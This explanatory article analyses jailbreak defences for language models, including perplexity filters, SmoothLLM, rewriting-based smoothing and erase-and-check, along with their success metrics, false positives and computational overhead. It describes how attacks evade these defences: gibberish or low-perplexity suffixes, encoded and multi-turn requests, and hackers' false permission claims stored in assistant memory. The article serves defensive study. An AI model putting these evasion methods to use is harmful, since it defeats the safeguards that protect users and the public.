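# Why jailbreak defences depend on assumed attack types and add computational overhead

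## How jailbreak defences work and how their success and cost are measured

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. A jailbreak defence is any method that tries to prevent this, such as training the model further, screening prompts or checking answers. Most defences are designed around an assumed attack type and tend to protect less well against other attacks. Most also add computation, either once during training or with every query. Judging a defence therefore means measuring how many attacks still succeed, how many harmless requests it blocks, and how much computation it adds.

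### How a model answers and why it refuses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. One run of the model over its input is called a forward pass. The model can process a whole prompt in a single forward pass, but each token of the answer needs another, so an answer of 300 tokens takes about 300 passes. Much of the difference in computational overhead between defences comes from this difference between processing a prompt and generating an answer. A backward pass works back through the same calculation to find how small changes in the model's internal numbers would alter its output. These rates of change are called gradients, and training uses them to adjust the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds.

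A model trained only to predict the next token can complete harmful requests, so developers train it further to refuse them. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and developers train the model to favour the kinds of answers rated highly. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, notes that this feedback can be inconsistent, flawed or incomplete. It also describes adversarial training, in which developers create attacks and train the model to resist them.

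Refusal training makes harmful answers less likely but not necessarily impossible. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2-7B, a model from 2023, 50 harmful requests in their original wording, with no jailbreak. With one try per request, their stricter automatic judge rated none of the answers harmful. With 100 tries per request, it rated at least one answer harmful for half of the requests.

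The newer *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from an industry consortium, tested eight open-weight systems, whose weights anyone can download, first with plain harmful requests and then with the same requests rewritten using known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The benchmark separates the hazard (the harm an answer could do) from the attack (the mechanism that gets the model to answer). A defence can look for either, but if it looks for the attack, the system can learn to reject harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks. Three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues list rejection of anything resembling a jailbreak as one possible explanation, along with real robustness and errors by the automatic judges.

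### Kinds of attack and kinds of access

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of jailbreak filters, sorts attacks into five broad kinds. People write some jailbreaks by hand and share them online. Search programs produce others by repeatedly altering a prompt and keeping the changes that bring the model closer to complying. A second language model can also write the attack, often revising it based on the target's replies. Disguised attacks hide the harmful request, for instance inside innocent-looking text or in a language with little coverage in safety training. Multi-turn attacks spread the request over several messages, each of which may look harmless on its own.

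What an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker can inspect the model's weights, internal activations and gradients. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) defines black-box access as the ability only to send queries and read the text that comes back. A prompt developed with white-box access to one model may also work on a model the attacker can only query. Luo and Han tried such transferred prompts on Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model from 2025. Within 15 queries per request, the best of them succeeded on 44 of 100 harmful requests, compared with 5 for the plain requests. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), also classifies attacks by what the attacker knows. This knowledge becomes important when the attacker is adaptive, meaning that they change the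 attack in response to the defence.

Limited access to a model also restricts defenders. A company that rents a model through a remote interface cannot read its activations, so it cannot use a defence that depends on them.

### Where a defence can act

Luo and Han divide the path from training to answer into six stages. For most purposes four places are enough.

| Place | What the defence does | Access the defender needs | When the cost falls |
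|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Changes the weights so that the model refuses more attacks or loses harmful abilities | White-box | Mostly once, before release |
| Prompt | Blocks a suspicious prompt or rewrites it | Black-box | Every query, before the answer |
| Inside the model | Reads activations or gradients, or steers the answer as it forms | White-box | Every query, during processing |
| Answer | Blocks or revises the finished answer | Black-box | Every query, after the answer |

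A guardrail is a check that reads prompts, activations or answers and can block them without changing the model's weights. Other surveys classify defences differently. For example, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) groups detectors of internal signals with safety training, as model-level defences. Developers also combine defences at different points in the system, so that an attack has to get past each of them. A jailbreak succeeds against a model with a guardrail only if the guardrail lets the exchange through and the model still produces the harmful content.

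### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the harmful answer despite the defence. If 30 out of 200 attempts succeed, the rate is 15%.

For a detector placed in front of a model, *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) multiplies the attack success rate against the model alone by one minus the detection rate. If 40% of attempts succeed against the model alone and the detector stops 90% of attacks, the combined success rate is 0.40 × 0.10, or 4%. This calculation is accurate only if the detector stops attempts that would succeed as often as it stops attempts that the model would refuse anyway. That condition did not hold in one of Wang and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from 2024. Without a guardrail, 13 of 100 prompts from a search-based attack succeeded. A prompt filter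 called Llama Guard let 39 of the 100 through, which by multiplication should have left about 5 successes, but there were 10. The model is old, but the same error can occur with newer ones.

The number of attempts changes the figure as well. Suppose testers try each of 100 harmful requests ten times, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. Averaged over attempts, the rate is 5%. Many studies instead count a request as broken if any one of its attempts works. On that count the same data could give 5%, if all the successes fell on five requests, or 50%, if each fell on a different one. When attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

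1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. When an attacker can easily retry, the relevant figure is the chance of success across all attempts.

A person, or more often a program, must also decide whether an attack succeeded. Maple and colleagues found no standard definition of success. Depending on the study, an attack succeeds if the model avoids an explicit refusal, makes a real attempt at an answer, or delivers what the harmful request asked for. The choice of definition can greatly change the measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues scored attacks in little-spoken languages in two ways across three models. A keyword check, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave a success rate of 96.0%. A language model that scored how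 specific and convincing each answer was gave 2.7%. When the researchers read 50 of the answers from one model, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) concludes that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and measure it validly. It likens the usual practice to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. A lower attack success rate in one paper than in another is weak evidence of a better defence unless the attempts, the judge and the harmful requests match.

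### False positives and the threshold

The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that a defence blocks or refuses. If it blocks 20 of 1,000 harmless prompts, the rate is 2%. Attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, so even a low rate can mean that most blocked prompts are harmless. For example, a service might receive a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. A detector that catches 90% of attacks with a false positive rate of 2% would stop 900 attacks and block 19,980 harmless prompts, so about 96% of the prompts it blocked would be harmless.

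Most detectors give each prompt a score and block those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless prompts. Developers usually choose an acceptable false positive rate (the share of harmless prompts blocked) first, then set the threshold to match it. For a rate of 5% on 1,000 harmless prompts, the threshold goes just below the fiftieth-highest score, so that 50 prompts are blocked.

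Accepting slightly more false positives can sharply increase the share of attacks a detector catches. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors that read a model's internal signals, using four models from 2023 and 2024. On Llama 2, one detector caught 11.4% of one family of attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%, because that family's scores fell in a narrow band just below the first threshold. Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Here the AUROC was 0.942, close to the maximum of 1, even though the detector missed almost nine in ten attacks at the first threshold.

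The threshold also depends on which harmless prompts the developer used to set it. When Tehabsim and colleagues set the same detector's threshold to allow 5% false positives on a curated collection of instructions, the false positive rate on prompts from real users was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. Resetting the threshold with real prompts brought the rate back near 5%, but on Llama 2 average detection across twelve attack families then fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Harmless test prompts that are too easy can therefore make a detector look far stronger than it is, even when the attacks stay the same.

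### Overhead

Overhead is the extra computation, delay or memory that a defence adds to training or to answering a query. Computation is the additional arithmetic, which developers usually count in forward and backward passes, processor time or money. Delay is the additional time a user waits. Wang and colleagues define it as

extra delay = T(guardrail + model) − T(model),

where T is the average response time. If a model takes 2.0 seconds alone and 2.3 seconds with its guardrail, the extra delay is 0.3 seconds. They define memory overhead in the same way, as the difference in peak memory on the graphics processors that run the system.

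A defence can add little overhead on one measure and a lot on another. A guard model that runs on separate hardware at the same time as the main model may add almost no delay, but it still needs its own memory and computation. A defence that sends several versions of a prompt to the protected model needs little or no extra memory but multiplies the computation.

A check on the answer usually has to wait until the model has finished writing, and Wang and colleagues found that the same guard model consistently added more delay when it checked answers than when it checked prompts. On attack traffic, a prompt check can even make responses faster than they would be with no defence, because the model doesn't generate answers to blocked prompts. Harmless queries get no such saving, so an average over both kinds of traffic will understate the delay a prompt filter adds in real use if the test contains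 a much larger share of attacks than the service would see.

### Paying once or paying per query

Unlike a guardrail, a defence applied during training adds its computation before release, and the finished model may answer queries no more slowly than before. Dividing this added computation, C, by the number of queries the model later answers, Q, gives a per-query figure, C/Q, that can be compared with a guardrail's overhead.

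As an example with invented numbers, suppose that training a model to resist a set of attacks costs C = $100,000 and adds nothing to the cost of later queries, while a guardrail that stops the same attacks costs g = $0.001 per query. Over Q queries, training costs C/Q per query, so it is cheaper than the guardrail when Q is greater than C/g, which is 100 million queries. At 10 million queries, training costs $0.01 per query, ten times as much as the guardrail. At a billion queries, it costs $0.0001 per query, a tenth as much. A service that handles 10 million queries a day breaks even after ten days, and training saves more with each query after that.

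That result holds only while one round of training is enough. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), a study of detection from internal signals, describes training-based defences as resource-intensive and in need of continual updates as attacks change. Suppose the developer has to pay the full $100,000 again each time a new attack gets through. The training cost per query then depends on how many queries the service answers between training runs. With a new run every 30 days, the service answers 300 million queries per run, and training costs about $0.0003 per query, still well below the cost of the guardrail. With a new run every week, it answers 70 million, and training costs about $0.0014 per query. The guardrail is then cheaper however long the service runs, because each $100,000 is spread over only one week of queries.

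Guardrails need updates too. If each new attack also requires a $20,000 update to the guardrail, training costs less when the interval between updates exceeds (100,000 − 20,000)/0.001, or 80 million queries, which this service handles in eight days. That interval depends partly on the defence. A model that resists only the attacks in its training data will need retraining as soon as attackers find a different one. If its resistance carries over to unfamiliar attacks, the same training cost can be spread over far more queries.

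## What it means for a defence to assume an attack type

How well a defence works against unfamiliar attacks depends largely on what its developers knew or believed when they built it. This knowledge can cover what attack text looks like, which attacks people have used before, which content is forbidden, and what access, resources and information the attacker has. Strictly, only the first two are knowledge of an attack type, because the others describe the harm and the attacker.

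### Four kinds of prior knowledge

A filter that blocks gibberish relies on an assumption about how attack text looks, which is that jailbreaks contain gibberish. Its developers can build it from that assumption without a collection of jailbreaks.

Other defences learn from a sample of jailbreaks. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* trained classifiers to tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts by the activations they produce inside a model, then used the results to choose layers for the model to skip. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training, this blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. For wider coverage, the paper suggests adding more kinds of attack or refining the thresholds. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *DoubtProbe* that new jailbreaks keep appearing and nobody can list them all in advance, so a classifier fitted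 to a collection may lag behind. Widening its coverage may also make it more cautious, so that it refuses more harmless requests.

Knowledge of forbidden content does not depend on how the attacker asks, so a classifier trained on rules about content can look for, say, instructions for making a weapon, whatever the prompt looked like. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) found that attack strings resembling ordinary text had an advantage against a filter that scored how natural the prompt looked, but not against one that judged the meaning of the answer. However, a content classifier also learns from examples, and if those include jailbreaks, it may partly learn what jailbreaks look like.

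Security researchers call a set of assumptions about an attacker's means a threat model. Yin and colleagues assume that the attacker has only black-box access to the model and cannot see the inner workings of the defence. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) limits the number of model evaluations an attacker can use, and allowed 513,000 in its tests. Such assumptions can fail even if the attacks stay the same, for example if someone leaks the weights or computation becomes cheaper.

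### The perplexity filter

The perplexity filter is a simple defence based on how attack text looks. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text *x* of *n* tokens,

PPL(*x*) = exp( −(1/*n*) × Σ log P(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) ),

where the sum runs over all *n* tokens and P is the probability that the model gave each token after reading the ones before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, the same as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step.

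Ordinary prose is fairly predictable, so its perplexity is low. GCG, an automated attack from 2023, adds a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request. This suffix doesn't have to be readable and is usually gibberish, so a language model gives most of its tokens a very low probability. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), an audit of six defences, reports that nearly 90% of the GCG strings in Alon and Kamfonas' *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (2023) had a perplexity above 1,000.

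Averaging over the whole prompt can hide a short gibberish suffix. Suppose a prompt has 100 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 1/20, followed by 20 gibberish tokens, each with a probability of 1/5,000. The gibberish alone has a perplexity of 5,000, but the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 50. Some filters therefore score short windows of text and block the prompt if any window's perplexity is too high.

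Jain and colleagues tested both versions on five models from 2023. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a list of plain harmful requests, so that none of those requests would trigger the filter. The whole-prompt version caught at least 99% of GCG prompts on every model, and the windowed version caught all of them. However, the whole-prompt version also blocked an average of 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed version blocked an average of 9%, ranging from 2% to 16% depending on the model.

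*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which concerns hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads, suggests one cause: code, web addresses and mathematics often have high perplexity even when they are harmless. The paper also notes that a well-built filter may add no computation, since the model calculates the necessary probabilities anyway.

To reduce false positives, Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on each prompt's perplexity and length. The classifier detected most attacks in their test set, but training it made the defence depend on a sample of attacks as well as a description of them.

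Hu, Chen and Ho (2024, *Gradient Cuff*) tested the whole-prompt filter against a wider range of attacks. Besides GCG, they used PAIR and TAP, in which another language model writes the prompt, and AutoDAN, which also produces readable text. They set the threshold so that the filter blocked about 5% of harmless prompts. The table shows, for two models from 2023, the share of prompts that either the filter or the model refused.

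| Prompts | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 100% |
| PAIR | 24% | 74% |
| TAP | 18% | 92% |
| AutoDAN | 1% | 83% |
| Harmless prompts | 6% | 5% |

These figures overstate the filter's effect because they include the model's own refusals. Those refusals probably explain much of the gap between the two models, since Llama 2 gave far fewer harmful answers even without a defence. On Vicuna, the average refusal rate across six attacks rose from 23% without a defence to 40% with the filter. The average would rise by about the same 17 percentage points if the filter blocked GCG every time, where it had always succeeded before, and had no effect on the other five attacks.

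Results on newer models are similar. Pratap and colleagues ran 100 readable jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, on six open-weight models. At five thresholds, a windowed perplexity filter flagged none of the resulting 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. This is somewhat expected, because they were studying attacks that read like ordinary text. The more informative finding is that such prompts were already public and still worked on some recent models.

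### The argument about attackers who adapt

GCG prompts replayed against a new filter are static attacks, fixed before the defence was designed. Four premises give the reason for doubting that success against static attacks carries over to an adaptive attacker, who responds to the defence's design or behaviour:

1. The developers fit the defence to a description or sample of attacks, A.
2. The measured success of the defence covers inputs like those in A.
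3. The attacker chooses an attack after the developers have fixed the defence.
4. Some attack outside A works.

A defence's success on A therefore does not bound its success against that attacker. Let *s*(*a*) be the probability that attack *a* gets a harmful answer despite the defence. A test on A estimates the average of *s*(*a*) over the attacks in A, but the attacker wants the highest *s*(*a*) among all the attacks they can find. Yin and colleagues define the attacker's aim as the highest probability, over all possible prompts, that the defence lets the prompt through and the model gives a harmful answer.

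A defence's average attack success rate across attack types can be close to 0 even if one type succeeds almost every time. With the perplexity filter on Vicuna-7B, an attacker using GCG would have got no answers. The same attacker would have got answers to almost 99% of requests by switching to AutoDAN, if any answer without a stock refusal phrase counts as a success.

The argument shows that a good result on A cannot rule out failure, provided all four premises hold. It does not show whether a particular defence will fail.

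### What the developers fitted and what they measured

A defence clearly assumes an attack type when its developers trained it on one. In other cases the assumption may be unstated. Jain and colleagues set their perplexity threshold without using any jailbreaks, but they had already assumed that attacks would be gibberish when they chose to measure perplexity.

Pratap and colleagues propose a way to make such assumptions explicit. For each of their six defences, they wrote down the property that attacks must have for the defence to work. Before inspecting the data, they predicted the results they would see if attacks lacked that property. For the perplexity filter, they predicted almost no detections at any threshold, and the results matched.

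Developers could refute the claim that jailbreak defences depend on assumed attack types by showing that their defence works equally well against every form of attack. Unlearning might provide such evidence if it works against attacks that were not used to develop it, because it aims to remove a harmful ability and does not need to recognise the request.

The second premise, about what the test measured, is partly statistical. If a filter stops 100 out of 100 attacks drawn independently from A, its developers can be 95% confident that it would stop at least 97% of further attacks drawn in the same way. Hu and colleagues' GCG test probably supports a weaker claim. It used a universal suffix (a single string intended to work with many requests), so the 100 prompts were not independent examples of gibberish.

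Attacks of the same type can differ enough to change how well a defence works. Pratap and colleagues' audit included a monitor that rereads a conversation after every turn to catch multi-turn attacks. Earlier work had reported a 93% success rate for the monitor on a benchmark of such attacks. In the audit, which used different multi-turn attacks, it flagged only 12% of the successful jailbreaks, along with 15% of the conversations in which no jailbreak succeeded. Pratap and colleagues attribute the gap to the benchmark, in which the separate parts of each request looked more suspicious. Some of the gap may also come from the audit, because the researchers had to supply part of the monitor's decision rule and the two success rates measure slightly different things.

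A test can also include attack types outside A. If a defence stops these held-out types, its measured success covers more than the attacks its developers fitted it to, and an attacker has to search more widely for one that works. But held-out attacks are usually static too. The testers choose them without trying to find the defence's weakest point, so the result is still an average over a fixed set.

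### Attackers who do not adapt

Many real attackers may never respond to a defence, which would undermine the third premise. The most direct evidence comes from *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco Talos, a security research group. Talos studied prompt logs that hackers had left on computers running AI coding tools and found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate tricks. Most of the time, the hackers claimed to have permission for what they were doing, and the model complied.

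Researchers who study network intrusion detection make the same objection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence that any real attacker had ever used gradients to evade an intrusion detection system. If this also holds for language models, developers who prepare for attackers with full access to the model may be adding protection they rarely need.

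According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the researchers found the Talos logs because the hackers had exposed them online by mistake, so careful attackers are probably under-represented. A claim of permission is often true in software security, where professionals have legitimate reasons to ask a model to find weaknesses. The same claim may be much less effective on subjects that hardly anyone has a good reason to ask about.

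Attackers who use simple methods may be capable of more, because nobody has a reason to try harder when simply claiming to have permission works. When models did refuse, some of the hackers changed their approach. One moved to an uncensored model, which completed the task. Others divided a task between sessions, or stored a claim of permission in the assistant's memory so that it would apply to every later conversation. Being able to react to a refusal is enough to make an attacker adaptive, and none of these changes required knowledge of how the safeguards worked.

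Attackers can also work without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) addresses the objection that real attackers do not compute gradients by noting that they could search by trial and error instead. Attackers without access to a model's internals search less efficiently, but they are still not limited to an attack chosen in advance.

The perplexity filter would do little better if no attacker adapted to it. A claim of permission in fluent English has ordinary perplexity, so the filter would miss it even if the attacker did not know the filter existed. For a similar reason, Pratap and colleagues deliberately used attacks that nobody had adjusted to the defences. If a defence fails against prompts already in circulation, the failure cannot be blamed on unusually determined attackers.

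Evidence that attackers do not adapt therefore supports a defence only if the attacks they already use fall within A. For a service with mostly casual attackers, a static test on a representative sample of their prompts could be quite informative. Its operators could check whether attackers adapt by recording what they do after a refusal. If nearly all give up, the third premise is false for most of the service's attackers. That would be less reassuring where a single success could do great harm, because the few who persist would matter most.

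### Attacks outside the description

Early results suggested that, for the perplexity filter, there might be no working attack outside A. In September 2023, Jain and colleagues adapted GCG to the filter by making it search for suffixes that were both effective and low in perplexity. It struggled to achieve both. When they weighted low perplexity as heavily as they could while keeping the attack effective, the prompts almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. With more weight, the attack did worse than plain harmful requests. They concluded that, given the search programs then available, the filter succeeded even against an attacker who knew all about it.

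That last condition soon stopped holding. In October 2023, *AutoDAN*, which is not the attack of the same name that Hu and colleagues tested, produced suffixes with a perplexity of 12. The median for ordinary user prompts was 126, so a threshold low enough to block these suffixes would also have blocked more than half of ordinary prompts. A failed adaptive attack therefore shows only that the testers could not break the defence with the tools they had. For this reason, researchers who later retested twelve published defences tuned their attacks to those defences.

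Better filters still let some readable attacks through. *LatentBreak* (2025) tested a filter that scores the most surprising stretch of a prompt. On open-weight models, the filter reduced the success of GCG and three other attacks to nearly zero, but the paper's own attack, which keeps the prompt readable, still succeeded at a substantial rate. Attackers have also had years to adapt. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) notes that attacks now need low perplexity in practice, and that many methods already build it in. The filter is still useful because it rules out a low-effort, automatic kind of attack. Jain and colleagues argue that a defence is worthwhile if it greatly increases the computation an attacker needs, even if it can eventually be beaten.

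Whether an attack outside A works also depends on the model behind the defence. With no defence in place, four of the six models in Pratap and colleagues' audit refused all 100 readable jailbreaks, so this collection provides no evidence that an attack outside A works on them. Phi-4 answered 24 and Granite 4.1 answered 56. But when the researchers spread requests over four turns, with the conversation monitor running, every model gave some harmful answers. The attacks succeeded in between 5% of conversations, on OLMo-3.1, and 76%, on DeepSeek-R1, which had refused every single-turn attack.

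A mathematical proof could in principle refute the fourth premise, but it would have to cover every prompt that an attacker could write. Some defences come with narrower guarantees, for example against any suffix up to a certain length. Such a guarantee holds for attacks that fit this description and does not cover a readable prompt with no suffix to remove.

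## Defences that test many altered copies of a prompt

SmoothLLM and erase-and-check, two 2023 defences with guarantees of this narrower kind, make many altered copies of a prompt and test each one. Neither has to recognise attack text. SmoothLLM relies on the attack failing when a few of its characters change, while erase-and-check relies on exposing the harmful request by deleting the tokens the attacker added. Both repeat their tests for every query, so their overhead depends largely on the number of copies.

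### How SmoothLLM works

GCG suffixes are fragile, as Robey, Wong and colleagues found in *SmoothLLM* (2023). Randomly changing 10% of the characters in a suffix could cut its success rate to below 1% on Vicuna and Llama 2. SmoothLLM uses this fragility in four steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change a fixed percentage of the characters in each.
2. Have the model answer every copy.
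3. Judge whether each answer is a jailbreak.
4. Take the majority verdict and return one of the answers that agrees with it.

The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, because the defence has no way of locating a suffix.

Robey and colleagues call a suffix *k*-unstable if the attack fails exactly when *k* or more of its characters change. This assumption lets them calculate α, the probability that one altered copy does not jailbreak the model. The probability that the whole defence succeeds is then

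Σ C(N, *t*) × α^*t* × (1 − α)^(N − *t*),

where *t* runs from half of N (rounded up) to N, and C(N, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the defence succeeds 99.4% of the time. With α = 0.3, it succeeds only 15% of the time, which is worse than using a single altered copy. Voting amplifies whichever outcome is more likely, so extra copies cannot rescue the defence when most altered copies still work.

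### Which attacks break when characters change

With more than six copies, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to below 1% on both models. Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive version of GCG, which they tuned on an approximation of the defence because gradients cannot pass through SmoothLLM itself. The adaptive version did no better than ordinary GCG, but it was still a suffix attack, so the result is little evidence about attackers who switch to readable prompts.

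In 2024, Hu and colleagues tested SmoothLLM on Vicuna-7B with a wider range of attacks. The model refused 56% of GCG prompts, none of the AutoDAN prompts, and 91% of requests encoded in Base64, which represents text as letters, digits and symbols. The likely reason for the gap between Base64 and AutoDAN is that changing some characters garbles an encoded request but leaves a readable prompt understandable.

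The GCG figure looks much worse than the original result, probably in part because Hu and colleagues identified refusals by searching for stock phrases such as apologies. Robey and colleagues had noticed that a model given a heavily altered prompt often replies that the question is meaningless, which a keyword check can count as a successful attack. Across all six attacks on Vicuna, the keyword check gave a success rate of 59% against SmoothLLM. When GPT-4 judged the answers instead, the rate was 24%, compared with 46% for the undefended model. SmoothLLM therefore roughly halved the harmful answers, partly by damaging the requests.

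Even for GCG, the *k*-unstable assumption is only approximately true. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how often GCG prompts still worked on Llama 2 after *k* characters of the suffix had changed. The success rate fell gradually, roughly following

0.292 × e^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013,

so it levelled off at about 1.3% and never reached zero. They replaced the strict assumption with a probabilistic one: once *k* or more characters change, the attack still works with probability at most ε. For ε = 5%, their curve gives *k* = 6, and they estimate that ten copies are then typically enough for the defence to succeed 95% of the time. This certificate is more realistic, but it makes the defence's guarantee depend on a sample of attacks. Developers have to fit the curve separately for each attack and model, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that PAIR would need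 a higher *k* than GCG.

SmoothLLM seems to do very little against readable jailbreaks on newer models. In the 2026 audit by Pratap and colleagues, jailbreaks succeeded at an average rate of 13.3% across six models without a defence and 15.2% with SmoothLLM. On Phi-4, the rate rose from 24% to 38%. The researchers suggest that random errors in the text may weaken a model's tendency to refuse when it is already borderline. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because the rise had a *p*-value of about 0.03 in a study of 30 pairs of models and defences, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. Success rates also rose by up to 11 percentage points with defences that can only block prompts, which suggests that some of the differences come from the judge, the implementation or chance.

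### What the copies cost

In Hu and colleagues' tests, SmoothLLM with 110 copies took 4.24 seconds per query, compared with 0.41 seconds for the undefended model. Peak memory rose from 26 to 43 gigabytes. The time grew only about tenfold, presumably because a graphics processor can work on many copies at once, but the processor still has to do the arithmetic for every copy. Processing copies together would save less time on a busy service, whose processors are already handling many users' queries at once.

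Using fewer copies reduces SmoothLLM's overhead, and the defence can still block most GCG attacks. In Robey and colleagues' tests, using just two copies with 10% of characters replaced cut GCG's success rate from 98% to 14% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3% on Llama 2. They also argue that attackers bear most of the computational burden, since GCG needs about 256,000 queries to find one suffix, while SmoothLLM typically needs no more than 20 to answer a prompt. However, an attacker can reuse a suffix, while the operator must run extra queries for every prompt from every user. With ten copies, the operator makes nine extra queries per prompt and reaches 256,000 extra queries after about 28,400 prompts.

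SmoothLLM also lowers the quality of answers, because the model responds to a corrupted version of the user's prompt. This happens even though its false positive rate was at most 0.4% in Hu and colleagues' tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing would score about 25%, Llama 2 scored 27% with SmoothLLM and 41% with a perplexity filter, which leaves the prompt unchanged. SmoothLLM altered 20% of the characters in that test. With 5% altered, Robey and colleagues found a smaller loss on a test of everyday physical reasoning, from 76.7% to 70.3%.

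### Rewriting the copies

Rewording a prompt should do less damage to harmless prompts than changing random characters. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) introduced SemanticSmooth, which makes copies of a prompt by paraphrasing, summarising, translating or otherwise rewriting it. The method is based on the assumption that an attack depends on its exact wording, so a rewrite that keeps the meaning will break it.

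*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in a defence called DR-Smoothing, which randomly damages each copy and then rewrites it to repair the damage. The table shows results for static attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, a model from 2024. AutoDAN-Turbo is an automated attack that combines several jailbreak strategies. The last column shows accuracy on a test of following harmless instructions.

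| Defence | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN-Turbo success | Instruction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 32% | 60% | 62% |
| SmoothLLM | 12% | 24% | 53% | 31% |
| SemanticSmooth, random choice of rewrite | 7% | 26% | 52% | 43% |
| SemanticSmooth, learned choice | 2% | 14% | 46% | 56% |
| DR-Smoothing, random choice of rewrite | 3% | 20% | 52% | 52% |
| DR-Smoothing, learned choice | 1% | 10% | 38% | 58% |

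Rewriting preserves far more of the model's usefulness and stops more attacks. But much of the improvement depends on a small network that learns which rewrite to use for each prompt, and Lin and colleagues trained that network on both jailbreaks and harmless prompts. When the rewrite was chosen at random instead, neither method was very effective against AutoDAN-Turbo.

Paraphrasing did worse in Pratap and colleagues' audit. With seven rewritten copies per prompt, attacks succeeded 16.0% of the time on average, slightly more than the 13.3% without a defence. They explain that the harmful intent of these jailbreaks lies in their meaning, which a good paraphrase preserves. PAIR prompts may be more vulnerable to paraphrasing because PAIR adjusts its wording to a particular model's replies, and a rewrite can undo some of that adjustment.

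DR-Smoothing took 7.7 seconds with ten copies and 1.6 seconds with two, compared with 0.7 seconds for a single query. Two copies stopped GCG on Llama 2 almost as well as ten did. However, the guarantee in the paper's title does not extend to this cheaper setting. To guarantee success with probability 1 − ε, the paper's theorem requires each altered copy to produce a refusal with probability at least

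1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

For a 95% guarantee with ten copies, each altered copy of an attack must have about a 0.89 probability of producing a refusal. With two copies, the required probability would be more than 1, and the theorem's 95% guarantee requires at least six copies. Even then, the developers need to know how often altered copies of an attack produce a refusal, which they cannot measure for an attack they have never seen.

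### Erase-and-check and its certificate

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proposed erase-and-check, a defence that deletes text instead of changing it. It uses a safety filter that labels text harmful or safe. In its simplest form, erase-and-check runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a chosen maximum of *d* deleted tokens. If the filter labels any version harmful, the defence rejects the prompt.

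Suppose the filter would flag a harmful request P, and an attacker adds a suffix of at most *d* tokens to it. One of the deletions removes exactly that suffix and leaves P, so erase-and-check must reject the prompt. It therefore detects harmful requests with such suffixes at least as often as the filter detects the same requests without them. Kumar and colleagues found that Llama 2, used as the filter, detected 92% of harmful requests without suffixes. They also trained a version of DistilBERT, a much smaller language model, for the task, and it detected all 120 requests in its test.

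This guarantee is strong within its limits. Developers can calculate it without any example attacks, and it covers both readable and gibberish suffixes. But it holds only if the attacker leaves the original request intact, adds no more than *d* tokens, and puts them where the defence looks for them. If the attacker rewords the request or hides it in a long story, deleting tokens won't uncover the original. Pratap and colleagues found an average attack success rate of 13.2% with erase-and-check, almost the same as without it, whether the defence deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

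### The number of checks

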